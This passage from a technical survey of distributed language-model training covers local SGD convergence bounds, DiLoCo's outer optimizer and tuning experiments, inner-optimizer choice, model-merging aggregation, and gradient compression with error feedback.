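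Theoretical results conflict on how the interval should change during a run. Stich's limit rises with the number of steps taken, which suggests exchanging often at first and less often later. Patel and colleagues suggest starting with local steps, because they make rapid progress, and switching to data-parallel training near the end to correct the point where the model settles. Stich analysed noisy gradients from shared data, while Patel and colleagues analysed exact gradients from differing data. Neither analysis strictly applies to language-model training, where *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the interval during the run and reports 27 percent less communication than DiLoCo in pretraining.

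### Local steps or a larger batch

A designer with a slow link can also do more work per exchange by using a larger batch. For a fair comparison, each worker computes $H$ gradients per round under both methods. In large-batch SGD, the workers compute all of them at the shared weights, and the average of all $NH$ gradients produces one accurate step. In local SGD, each worker uses its gradients for $H$ less accurate steps. Large-batch SGD cannot drift, and its worst-case excess loss is of the order of

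$$\frac{LD^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{NHR}}$$

Local SGD seems to have the advantage because it makes $H$ times as many updates. Woodworth and colleagues proved that it does for quadratic losses when all workers draw on the same data. The gradient of a quadratic is linear in the weights, so the average of the gradients at several points equals the gradient at the average point. The average of the workers' models therefore progresses as if they had been averaged at every step, and the first term in the bound falls to $LD^2/(HR)$. This argument fails in the one-weight example, even though both losses are quadratic, because the two workers have different gradient functions.

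For other convex losses, the comparison depends on $H$. If $L$, $D$ and $\sigma$ all equal 1 and there are many workers, large-batch SGD's excess loss falls as $1/R$ and the guarantee for local SGD falls as $1/(H^{1/3}R^{2/3})$. By this comparison, local steps are better only if $H$ is greater than $R$, which in a run of 100,000 steps per worker means averaging less than once every 316 steps. Woodworth and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained a simple classifier on 50,000 artificial data points. Local SGD did worse than large-batch SGD with 5 steps per round and far better with 200. They also proved that with short intervals and many workers, local SGD can be worse than a method in which each worker computes one gradient per round and then sits idle.

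Glasgow and colleagues showed that nobody can improve the guarantee for local SGD under these assumptions, and drew a discouraging conclusion from it. They compared local SGD with two naive methods, large-batch SGD and training on one machine while ignoring all the others. The better of the two always has a guarantee at least as good as that of local SGD. The algebra shows why. In the worst case, large-batch SGD loses $LD^2/R$ by making few updates, and a single machine loses $\sigma D/\sqrt{HR}$ by having noisy ones. The noise-drift term of local SGD is exactly a weighted geometric mean of these two quantities:

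$$\frac{(L\sigma^2D^4)^{1/3}}{H^{1/3}R^{2/3}}=\left(\frac{LD^2}{R}\right)^{1/3}\left(\frac{\sigma D}{\sqrt{HR}}\right)^{2/3}$$

A geometric mean lies between its two components, so one of the naive methods is always at least as good.

Differences between workers' data further weaken the case for local steps. According to *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (Woodworth, 2020), local SGD has a worse guarantee than large-batch SGD unless those differences are very small, however often the workers communicate. In 2024, Patel and colleagues proved a lower bound that extends this result to workers whose loss functions share a minimum but differ in curvature. They proved that the best possible method for this class of problems is an accelerated version of large-batch SGD, which uses a form of momentum.

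They also conjectured that the missing condition was similar curvature across workers. If drift requires the workers to have different curvatures, as in the one-weight example, local steps should help when the curvatures are similar. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026) proved this for general convex losses in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* Their guarantee replaces the $LD^2/R$ term, which local work could not reduce, with $LD^2/(HR)$ and $(L\tau^2)^{1/3}D^2/R^{2/3}$, where $\tau$ is the largest difference in curvature between workers. If $\tau$, the gradient noise and the disagreement at the minimum are all small, local SGD provably beats large-batch SGD with the same amount of communication. Simulations in *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025), which vary the differences in gradient and in curvature separately, support the underlying theory.

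### Whether the theory applies to language models

Local SGD has performed better in training experiments than its worst-case bounds imply. On a standard image-recognition task, *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018) found that local SGD on 8 GPUs reached the target accuracy in half the time that large-batch SGD needed on 16. The comparison is in hours rather than rounds, so it includes the time saved on communication, but local SGD was also more accurate on new images in the same experiments. The theory's assumptions explain part of the gap between the bounds and these results.

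The loss of any neural network with more than one layer is non-convex, so averaging two good models can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each on 600 images that the other did not see. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average was much worse than either. When they started from the same random weights, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Local SGD resembles the second case, because each round starts from shared weights. But the definition of local SGD does not imply that networks with a common starting point will average this well.

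Some theorems cover non-convex losses, but they guarantee less. Glasgow and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes small, which means only that the weights are near a flat point, where the model may still be poor. Their result also requires limits on how large gradients can get and how abruptly the curvature can change. The second condition excludes the functions on which local SGD does worst, whose curvature changes suddenly at one point. They argue that this condition may be realistic for practical losses, and it improves the guarantee. Researchers would have to measure whether it holds for a particular network, and with what constant.

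The assumption about differences between workers' data causes less trouble for language models, because one organization usually holds the text and can shuffle it. But shuffling leads back to the case of identical data, where the better of the two naive methods has a better guarantee than local SGD. The evidence from phones and similar devices is mixed. *Tighter Theory for Local SGD on Identical and Heterogeneous Data* (2019) reports experiments in which differing data severely harmed local SGD. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, found that the usual measure of disagreement between gradients is too pessimistic, because in many real tasks it was large even though the average drift at the optimum was nearly zero. But Patel and colleagues later showed that the alternative assumption Wang and colleagues proposed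 cannot establish an advantage over large-batch SGD either.

The assumption of plain SGD does not hold for language models, which are usually trained with optimizers such as AdamW. Woodworth and colleagues note that their result for quadratics excludes such adaptive methods. Khaled and colleagues wrote for people who train language models and ran experiments on these models, but their theorems concern convex losses and workers that use plain SGD. More recent work on pretraining has dropped some assumptions and kept others. For example, *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) still assumes smoothness and bounded gradient noise in its analysis of drift.

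Even if every assumption held, the formulas would not give a designer a value of $H$. In the GPT-2 example, four workers each process 128 sequences per step. If the run lasts 100,000 steps, Stich's expression gives $\sqrt{100{,}000/512}$, or about 14. If $b$ counts tokens instead of sequences, it gives 0.4, which is less than one step. The results differ because the rule leaves out constants, such as the noise per sample, that depend on what counts as a sample. For non-convex losses, Stich quotes a stricter limit of the order of $T^{1/4}N^{-3/4}$, or about 6 here. The DiLoCo runs by Charles and colleagues used an interval of 30. Stich warns that limits of this kind may be crude in practice.

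Putting the constants back shows why they are hard to use. In the bound for identical data, drift stays below ordinary sampling noise as long as

$$H\lesssim\frac{\sigma}{LD}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{T}}{N^{3/2}}$$

For the GPT-2 example, this is about 40 times $\sigma/(LD)$. The designer could estimate the noise $\sigma$ from a few batches, although it changes during training. $L$ and $D$ are harder to estimate, because $L$ has to hold for all the weights the run might visit and $D$ is the distance to a set of weights that nobody has found yet. The formula is more useful for showing how the interval should change with the setup. It implies that intervals can be longer in longer runs and must be shorter with more workers, and a researcher can test both predictions by training models.

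### The knowledge this step requires

An engineer who understands all-reduce can program local SGD in an afternoon, and the theory of drift uses calculus and probability. Mangasarian and Solodov note that their theorem applies to any smooth error function, whether or not it comes from a neural network. A restricted system with a good knowledge of mathematics could therefore rederive the one-weight example, the bounds, and the case for similar curvatures.

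Such a system might still make the wrong choice. For identical data, the proved guarantees are better for a larger batch or a single machine, so a designer who relied on them would have little reason to try local SGD on a language model. Researchers kept studying it because it worked better in training runs than the theory predicted. Those results also led Wang and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues in both of their papers, to look for assumptions that would explain them. A theorist without these results could prove the same theorems, but would not know which of the many possible assumptions describe real training.

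## Adding an outer optimizer: DiLoCo and how it is tuned

Local SGD ends each round by replacing the shared weights with the average of the workers' weights. DiLoCo treats the change from the old weights to that average as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer. This adds no communication and very little computation, and it makes infrequent exchange work much better for language models. The second optimizer also adds settings, which researchers have tuned mostly by training models.

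### The algorithm

Each round begins with the same weights $\theta_t$ on all $N$ workers. Every worker takes $H$ steps on its own data with an inner optimizer, usually AdamW, and ends at its own weights $\theta_k$. An all-reduce then averages how far the workers have moved:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(\theta_t-\theta_k)$$

Researchers call this average the outer gradient or pseudo-gradient. The outer optimizer, usually Nesterov momentum, keeps a running sum $u$ of outer gradients and uses it to update the shared weights:

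$$u_t=\mu u_{t-1}+\Delta_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(\mu u_t+\Delta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the outer learning rate, and $\mu$ is the outer momentum, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old sum is kept each round. Every worker can compute this update from the same average, so all of them start the next round with the same weights. Each worker keeps its two AdamW running averages from one round to the next and never sends them, so an exchange carries one number per weight, as in data-parallel training.

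Suppose a shared weight is 1.00 and two workers move it to 0.90 and 0.94. They have reduced it by 0.10 and 0.06, so the outer gradient is 0.08, and plain averaging would give 0.92. With an outer learning rate of 0.7 and an outer momentum of 0.9, the running sum after the first round is also 0.08. The step is 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08), or about 0.106, so the new shared weight is about 0.894, further from 1.00 than either worker moved it. If the average reduction is 0.08 again in the second round, the step grows to 0.152. If it remains 0.08 for many rounds, the step approaches 0.56, seven times the average reduction. If successive rounds move the weight in opposite directions, the running sum stays small.

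Several older methods are special cases of DiLoCo. An outer learning rate of 1 without momentum gives plain averaging, which is local SGD if the inner optimizer is SGD. DiLoCo also works with a single worker, where there is nothing to average but the outer step still adjusts the weights every $H$ steps, as in the older optimizer Lookahead.

### The original experiments

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) chose Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer in *DiLoCo* after comparing it with plain SGD and Adam. They tuned the learning rate and any momentum for each. SGD and Adam did poorly, and Adam was also unstable.

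In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with a model of 150 million weights that they had already trained for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then trained it for 128 rounds of 500 steps each. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training on the same amount of data reached 15.30 and exchanged gradients 500 times as often. One worker with an eighth of the data reached 16.23. The comparison may have favoured DiLoCo, because Douillard and colleagues searched for good outer settings but left the inner ones unchanged. A data-parallel run with eight times the usual batch might have done better with a new learning rate.

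Two other results were better than the theory of local SGD would suggest. Sorting the training text by content, so that each worker saw a different kind, gave a final perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.08 for a random division. Having workers communicate every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

### Measuring the effect of scale

The later scaling study by Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo much more thoroughly. They trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight workers, using 20 tokens of text per weight for nearly all of them. For each combination of model size and number of workers, they tried five outer learning rates along with a grid of inner learning rates and batch sizes, extending the grid until the best values no longer lay at its edge. In this study, DiLoCo's disadvantage with eight workers shrank from 3.9 to 1.1 percent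 as the models grew.

They then fitted power laws to these results, used the laws to predict good settings for two larger models, and trained those models without further tuning. The table gives the held-out losses.

| Method | 4 billion weights | 10 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2.224 | 2.090 |
| DiLoCo, one worker | 2.219 | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, two workers | 2.220 | 2.086 |
| DiLoCo, four workers | 2.230 | 2.096 |

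At 10 billion weights, two workers did 0.19 percent better than data-parallel training and four did 0.29 percent worse. Differences this small could be partly chance, since each result comes from a single run. The power laws closely predicted the result for two workers but wrongly predicted an advantage for four. For two workers, the fitted curve crosses the data-parallel curve at about 2.5 billion weights and gives an advantage of about 0.2 percent at 10 billion. The separate curve for four workers crosses at about 4 billion and gives an advantage of about 0.35 percent at 10 billion. The predicted settings may have been slightly wrong, or the trend may flatten. Either way, a designer who wants to use many workers on a large model cannot rely on the curves alone.

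DiLoCo also works best with bigger batches than data-parallel training does. For a model with 2.4 billion weights, the fitted curves put DiLoCo's best total batch at about 2.5 times the data-parallel size with two workers, and 3.5 times with eight. A bigger batch means fewer sequential steps and lets more chips share the work, which can shorten a run even on a fast network.

### Surprises from the tuning runs

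The study's least expected result is that DiLoCo with one worker had a lower loss than ordinary training at every model size. At 2.4 billion weights, its loss was 2.317, compared with 2.326 for ordinary training. With one worker there is no communication to save, so the outer optimizer must improve the training itself. It also makes the result less sensitive to batch size. Doubling or quadrupling the batch hurt ordinary training badly but hardly affected DiLoCo with one worker.

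Charles and colleagues varied the number of steps between exchanges from 1 to 300 and found that the best outer learning rate rises with this interval. This was also surprising, because workers' models diverge more the longer they train separately, which might suggest using smaller outer steps. The best outer learning rate also rises with the number of workers.

The best outer learning rate does not depend on model size, at least above about 335 million weights, so a team can find it on a small model and use it for a large one. The best inner learning rate, however, falls as models grow.

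Exchanging after every step gave the worst loss of any interval tested. At intervals of 5 steps or more, the loss rose slowly as the interval grew, and more slowly for larger models. Exchanging more often does not always bring DiLoCo closer to data-parallel training, because DiLoCo applies its outer momentum on top of AdamW at every exchange.

### Explanations after the fact

Existing optimization theory offered little help with these results, partly because the outer gradient is usually not the gradient of any function. A short calculation shows why. For a true gradient, moving weight 1 slightly changes entry 2 of the gradient exactly as much as moving weight 2 changes entry 1, so the matrix of these effects is symmetric. Suppose a worker starts at a distance $e$ from the minimum and takes two SGD steps with learning rate $\gamma$, on batches whose quadratic losses have curvature matrices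 $A_1$ and $A_2$. Its total change in weights is

$$\gamma(A_1+A_2)\,e-\gamma^2A_2A_1\,e$$

The sum $A_1+A_2$ is symmetric, but the product $A_2A_1$ usually is not. With one step per round, the product does not appear, and the outer gradient is an ordinary gradient.

In *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, Agarwala (2026) called the reasons for DiLoCo's performance "mysterious" and studied a version simple enough to solve, which fits a linear regression with many weights using SGD as the inner optimizer and an outer step without momentum. Agarwala proved that, with one worker and an even number of inner steps, and under mild conditions, some outer learning rate above 1 makes this version converge faster in the long run than SGD at its own best learning rate.

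The advantage comes from how noise builds up within a round. For small steps, progress depends on the product $\eta\gamma$ of the outer learning rate $\eta$ and the inner learning rate $\gamma$. If $B$ is the total batch size, the noise from single steps is proportional to $\eta^2\gamma^2/B$, and the noise that builds up over two steps to $\eta^2\gamma^4N/B^2$. Halving the inner rate and doubling the outer one leaves the progress and the single-step noise unchanged but cuts the two-step noise to a quarter.

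The same formula shows that splitting a fixed batch among more workers hurts because the two-step noise grows with $N$. To compensate, Agarwala proposes dividing the inner learning rate by $\sqrt N$ and multiplying the outer one by $\sqrt N$. With four workers instead of one, the inner rate would halve and the outer rate would double. The change in the outer rate agrees with the observation that more workers need a higher one. But in the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best inner rate for four workers is about 1.5 times the rate for one, not half of it. The comparison is imperfect, because their best batch size also grew and they used AdamW. Anyone applying Agarwala's rule to a language model would still have to test it.

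*Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (Sharma, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) adds momentum and examines when training stays stable. The average error alone can be misleading. If each round multiplies the error by either 0 or 1.6 with equal probability, the average error falls by 20% per round, but the average squared error grows by 28%. For random quadratic losses, the paper derives an exact condition for the squared error to shrink.

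Noise may also explain why the best outer learning rate rises with the interval. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, and without noise, $H$ inner steps close a fraction $f=1-(1-\gamma\lambda)^H$ of the distance to the minimum. The outer steps are then stable if

$$\eta f<\frac{2(1+\mu)}{1+2\mu}$$

The right-hand side is 1.36 for a momentum of 0.9. With an inner learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 3, $f$ is 0.30 after one step and 0.97 after ten. The largest stable outer rate therefore falls from 4.5 to 1.4 as the interval grows, which is the opposite of the trend in the experiments. With noise included, the result depends on each worker's batch size. If the batch size is above a certain threshold, the noise in the outer gradient eventually shrinks towards zero as $H$ grows, and the range of stable outer settings widens towards the noise-free limit. With smaller batches, the noise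 grows, and the number of workers needed to average it out can rise exponentially with $H$. Large enough batches could therefore allow a higher outer rate at longer intervals, though a wider stable range need not raise the best rate.

Sharma and colleagues tested their conclusions on image classifiers and language models with up to a billion weights. They started pairs of runs from slightly different weights, gave both the same data, and measured whether the difference grew. The results largely agreed with the theory. A designer could use the same test to check whether a planned change, such as fewer workers or a longer interval, would make training unstable. But the theory assumes SGD as the inner optimizer, and Sharma and colleagues write that the settings in real DiLoCo runs today are "set by tuning".

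Experiments came before theory throughout this work. Douillard and colleagues had been using Nesterov momentum for over two years before Agarwala showed, in a simplified model without noise, that it can speed up convergence more than ordinary momentum does.

### Choosing the inner optimizer

DiLoCo's loss gets worse as a fixed amount of computation is divided among more workers, but a different inner optimizer can reduce this effect. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced AdamW with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each with its own strength, and Muon makes these strengths roughly equal.

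Thérien and colleagues report that Muon gave lower losses than DiLoCo at every scale they tested. With more than two workers, its performance also dropped less relative to its own data-parallel baseline than DiLoCo's did. They then trained models with 15 billion weights, using settings extrapolated from smaller models, and found that 16 workers did nearly as well as one. Changing the inner optimizer may also require new outer settings. Thérien and colleagues' example code uses an outer momentum of 0.6, while Charles and colleagues used 0.9.

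*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, October 2026) helps explain the advantage. It compares AdamW and Muon with other inner optimizers, including SOAP and SPlus. SOAP and SPlus rotate the gradient of each weight matrix into directions estimated from past gradients. SOAP then rescales each entry much as Adam does, while SPlus keeps only the sign of each entry of a running average. The table shows held-out losses for a model with 512 million weights and an exchange every 30 steps. The total batch is the same size for any number of workers, so with 96 workers each one processes only about ten sequences per step.

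| Inner optimizer | Data-parallel | 8 workers | 32 workers | 96 workers | Increase at 96 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

The best optimizer depends on the number of workers. SOAP has the lowest loss up to 32 workers, and SPlus has the lowest at 96. A designer who picked the best optimizer for ordinary training would choose SOAP and get a slightly higher loss at 96 workers than with SPlus.

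Belilovsky and colleagues also trained a model with 178 million weights by averaging the workers' weights after every step, without outer momentum, so the workers had no time to drift apart. With AdamW and 64 workers, the loss was still 3.157, compared with 2.880 for data-parallel training and 3.208 for DiLoCo with 30 local steps. Drift, the main concern of local SGD theory, therefore seems to cause only a small part of the increase in loss over data-parallel training.

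Much of the rest comes from each worker rescaling its own gradient before averaging. On its first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the same amount, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. If two workers have gradients of 3 and −1 for some weight, data-parallel training averages them to 1 and takes a full step. If each worker applies AdamW first, they take full steps in opposite directions, which cancel when averaged.

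SPlus also relies on signs, yet it handles many workers best, so something else must matter too. Belilovsky and colleagues divided the difference from the average data-parallel update into a systematic part and a random part. In the noisiest directions, the systematic part was only 7.5 to 19 percent as large as the random part. They argue that averaging works best when the random part is spread evenly over all directions, and AdamW concentrates it in a few. With 64 workers, the loss curved 460 to 730 times as sharply along AdamW's noisiest direction as along a random one, compared with 1.5 times for SPlus. Errors in AdamW's noisiest direction therefore raised the loss much more than errors in a random direction.

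This account does not explain why Muon did worse than AdamW when the workers averaged after every step, even though it did better when they averaged every 30 steps. Belilovsky and colleagues suspect the outer optimizer is the cause but have not confirmed it.

Their analysis also led to a practical rule for setting $\beta_2$, the decay factor in AdamW's running average of squared gradients. With more workers, each one averages over fewer tokens per step, so the designer should raise $\beta_2$ to keep the running average covering the same number of tokens. If 0.95 is right for eight workers, the rule gives about 0.994 for 64. At 512 million weights and 64 workers, this change alone lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849. Theory was more useful here than in most of DiLoCo's history, although the rule itself came from earlier experiments on training with small batches, and the researchers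 first observed that Muon beats AdamW and then looked for a cause.

### Sharing the optimizer's memory

Keeping AdamW's two running averages on each worker reduces communication, but each worker then bases them on its own small batches. A worker that joins partway through has no averages to start from. Local Adam instead synchronizes both averages along with the weights. It has a convergence proof, but each exchange carries three times as much data.

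Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2026), in *DES-LOC*, found a compromise by considering how fast the averages discount old values. With a decay factor of 0.95, the weight on old values halves in 13.5 steps. If workers synchronize such an average every 256 steps, they soon overwrite the shared value, so the exchange achieves little. With a factor of 0.9999, the weight takes about 6,900 steps to halve, so the average changes slowly and rarely needs synchronizing.

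DES-LOC therefore exchanges the weights every 256 steps, the running average of the gradient a third as often, and the running average of its square a sixth as often. For every 256 steps, a worker sends a mean of $1+\frac13+\frac16=1.5$ numbers per weight, half as many as under Local Adam. This reduces communication by a factor of 256/1.5, or about 170, compared with data-parallel training. DiLoCo with the same interval would reduce it by a factor of 256.

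Iacob and colleagues proved that, for SGD with momentum, synchronizing the momentum more often permits larger steps but does not change the long-run rate of convergence. Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Tests on language models confirmed that the weights need the most frequent exchange. The theory also suggests that keeping the averages local to each worker is risky, and this method did fail to converge on a two-weight test function with 256 workers.

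The danger of keeping averages local is harder to see in language-model training. A model with 1.7 billion weights trained this way reached good perplexity, but the numbers inside the network kept growing, which might cause trouble in a longer run. The benefit of DES-LOC was clearer when the researchers doubled the number of workers partway through a run. DES-LOC stayed stable, while the methods that keep averages local did worse.

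### Changing the interval during a run

The designer can also vary the interval during a run. Near the end, the inner learning rate is low and workers drift apart more slowly, so they can train alone for longer. *AutoLoCo* presents a controller that measures how far the workers have moved and how well their changes agree. The controller lengthens the interval when both measures stay close to their usual values and shortens it when they do not.

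A longer interval also means that each outer step covers more inner steps. If the interval grows by half at a constant inner learning rate, *AutoLoCo* raises the outer momentum to the power 1.5, so 0.9 becomes 0.85. The running sum then decays at the same rate per inner step as before. In this example, the method also multiplies the outer learning rate by about 2.2, unless a preset cap applies.

In a test with 215 million weights and eight workers, this reduced the number of exchanges from 100 to 73 and lowered the held-out loss from 2.802 to 2.784. Data-parallel training still did better, at 2.723. A separate test with four workers shows how much depends on the outer settings:

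| Version | Exchanges | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 100 | 2.825 |
| Variable interval only | 73 | 2.831 |
| Variable interval and adjusted momentum | 73 | 2.848 |
| Full method | 73 | 2.812 |

The argument for adjusting the momentum is reasonable, but adjusting it alone made the model worse. The loss fell below DiLoCo's only when the outer learning rate was also raised, as the findings of Charles and colleagues would suggest. A further correction, which divides the outer gradient by the relative length of the interval, raised the loss in pretraining but slightly improved the fine-tuning of a larger model. Whether *AutoLoCo* uses this correction depends on the task. The researchers derived the candidate formulas by reasoning and chose among them by experiment.

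### Merging the workers' changes

The methods described so far combine the workers' changes by simple averaging. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, looked for alternatives in research on model merging, which combines models that different people have fine-tuned from the same original. Each round of DiLoCo is similar, with the shared weights as the original and the workers' models as the fine-tuned versions.

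They tried five merging methods in place of averaging, using eight workers, a model with 178 million weights and no outer momentum. Averaging gave a loss of 2.990. Two methods that discard some of each worker's changes gave 2.997 and 2.993, and their loss rose as they discarded more. A method designed to remove overlap between the workers' changes gave 3.160. Iso-C gave 2.929, and a more elaborate version of it gave 2.986.

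Iso-C averages the workers' changes, then splits the average for each weight matrix into components and sets every component to their mean strength. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 1, each becomes 4. Horoi and colleagues added Nesterov momentum and called the result IsoLoCo. With 128 workers, its loss was 9.7 percent above that of data-parallel training, compared with 16.5 percent for DiLoCo. With a billion weights and eight workers, the gain was smaller: IsoLoCo's loss was 2.421 and DiLoCo's was 2.450.

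They also tested lowering the strongest components and raising the weakest separately. Lowering the strongest gave nearly the full benefit, while raising the weakest gave much less. A few dominant components in the averaged change seem to cause most of the harm, which fits the later findings on AdamW's noise. Horoi and colleagues leave a theory of why IsoLoCo works to future research. They chose which methods to try by analogy with merging, but only experiments could show that one of the five would clearly help.

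The ranking of these methods also depends on tuning. In the October 2026 study, Belilovsky and colleagues found that adjusting $\beta_2$ for the number of workers helped IsoLoCo more than it helped MuLoCo. After this adjustment, IsoLoCo with AdamW had a lower loss than MuLoCo when there were many workers, and it needed much less extra computation.

### What it takes to choose the settings

An engineer can program DiLoCo from its two equations and check the program on small examples like the one above. Choosing the settings takes far more work. If a team tries five inner learning rates and four batch sizes, data-parallel training needs 20 runs for each model size. DiLoCo needs 400 if the team also tries five outer learning rates and four numbers of workers, even with the interval, the outer momentum and the inner optimizer fixed.

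Knowing which settings carry over from small models to large ones saves most of the compute this search would take. That knowledge comes from published training runs. Theory would not have supplied it, because the existing analyses cover simpler inner optimizers and appeared after the experiments. A system without this knowledge could still run the search, since comparing losses requires no understanding of neural networks. But each comparison requires trained models, and the system would need good candidates to compare. Muon, Iso-C and the rule for $\beta_2$ all came from earlier research on training or merging neural networks.

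## Sending fewer bits: gradient compression and error feedback

On a slow link, workers that exchange only every 50 steps may still spend more time communicating than computing. The 10-billion-weight model from the bandwidth example computes for 40 seconds between exchanges, but each of its two workers must then send 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. The designer can let the workers train alone for longer, or shrink the message with a compressor, a function that replaces a vector with an approximation that takes fewer bits to send. Most compressor theory concerns ordinary gradients exchanged at every step, but researchers later applied the same tools to DiLoCo.

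### Four kinds of compressor

Suppose the gradient for four weights is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.05). Quantization rounds each entry to one of a few allowed values, so that it fits in fewer bits. Sign compression keeps only each entry's sign, which takes one bit, and a single scale for the whole vector. If the scale is the average absolute value, the message becomes (0.31, −0.31, 0.31, 0.31). Top-k keeps the k largest entries by absolute value, along with their positions, and sets the rest to zero, so top-1 gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0). Low-rank compression approximates the gradient of a whole weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 approximation has 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

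An unbiased compressor is random, and its output equals the original vector on average. Random-k, for example, picks k of the d entries at random and multiplies them by d/k. With k = 1, the first entry of the example becomes 3.2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.8. Each message has a large error, but the workers' errors are independent, so they partly cancel when the workers average their messages.

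Top-k, sign compression and rounding to the nearest value are biased, because their errors do not average to zero. For these, theorists usually require a contraction condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C(x)-x\|^2\le(1-\delta)\,\|x\|^2$$

$C(x)$ is the compressed vector, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $x$, and $\delta$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. A $\delta$ of 1 means no compression. For top-k, the error consists of the d − k entries smallest in magnitude. Their average square cannot exceed the average square of all the entries, so the condition holds with $\delta=k/d$. Top-1 on four weights therefore preserves at least 25 percent of the squared length, and in the example it preserves 86 percent.

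Picking k entries at random without rescaling them has the same $\delta$, so the condition cannot explain why top-k usually works better. The size of top-k's advantage depends on how much the gradient's entries vary in magnitude. Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2021), in *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, calculated that for 10,000 normally distributed entries, the five largest in magnitude account for about 14 times as much of the squared length as five random ones. Zukerman, Hamoud and Levy (2025), in *Beyond Communication Overhead*, describe the trade-off designers still face between unbiased compressors, which fit the standard theory of SGD, and biased ones, which generally train better models.

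### How top-k can diverge

Beznosikov and colleagues also constructed a problem on which top-1 makes training diverge. It has three workers and three weights, and worker 1's loss is

$$(-3x_1+2x_2+2x_3)^2+\tfrac14(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2)$$

The other two losses are the same except that the −3 multiplies $x_2$ in one and $x_3$ in the other. All three are lowest when every weight is zero. At the starting point (1, 1, 1), the workers' gradients are (−5.5, 4.5, 4.5), (4.5, −5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 4.5, −5.5). Their average is about 1.17 in every entry, so an uncompressed step lowers all three weights toward zero.

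With top-1, each worker sends only its −5.5. The average message is −1.83 in every entry, so the step raises all three weights equally. Because they remain equal, the next step raises them again. Each step multiplies the weights by $1+11\gamma/6$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, so they grow at any positive learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, nine steps take the weights from 1 to 1.18, whereas uncompressed training takes them to 0.90. Similar examples exist for any top-k that keeps fewer than half of the entries.

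In this example, the workers' data differ, and the largest entry in each worker's gradient points in the wrong direction for the group. Beznosikov and colleagues proved that top-k converges with a single worker and exact gradients when the loss is smooth and has a minimum amount of curvature, though it may take d/k times as many steps as training without compression.

Even on one machine, keeping only the sign of a noisy gradient can move a weight in the wrong direction. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give an example in which the gradient is 4 for a quarter of the samples and −1 for the rest. The average is 0.25, so the weight should fall. But three out of four gradients are negative, so an algorithm that uses only the sign of one sample's gradient at each step raises the weight on average.

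### Error feedback

Error feedback stores whatever the compressor left out and adds it to the next message. If $e_t$ is this memory, which starts at zero, each step computes

$$p_t=\gamma g_t+e_t,\qquad \Delta_t=C(p_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\Delta_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=p_t-\Delta_t$$

With several workers, each has its own memory, and the shared weights move by the average of the messages $\Delta_t$.

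Suppose the gradient is always (1, 0.3), the learning rate is 1, and the compressor is top-1. Without memory, the worker sends (1, 0) at every step and the second weight never moves. With memory, the second entry accumulates until it is the larger one:

| Step | Gradient plus memory | Sent | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.3) |
| 2 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
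| 3 | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| 4 | (1, 1.2) | (0, 1.2) | (1, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 0.3) | (2, 0) | (0, 0.3) |

After eight steps, the worker has sent a total of (7, 2.4). The uncompressed total would be (8, 2.4), and the missing 1 is in memory. Programmers use the same trick to add long lists of numbers in limited precision, by carrying each rounding error over to the next addition.

Error feedback also fixes the problem in the three-worker example. If the workers break ties in rotation, nine steps at a learning rate of 0.01 bring the weights down to 0.88. The weights still rise at every third step, when the workers send their negative entries, but they fall overall.

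Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this works for any compressor that satisfies the contraction condition. After $T$ steps, the smallest expected squared gradient so far is at most about

$$\frac{2f_0}{\gamma T}+\frac{\gamma L\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{4\gamma^2L^2\sigma^2(1-\delta)}{\delta^2}$$

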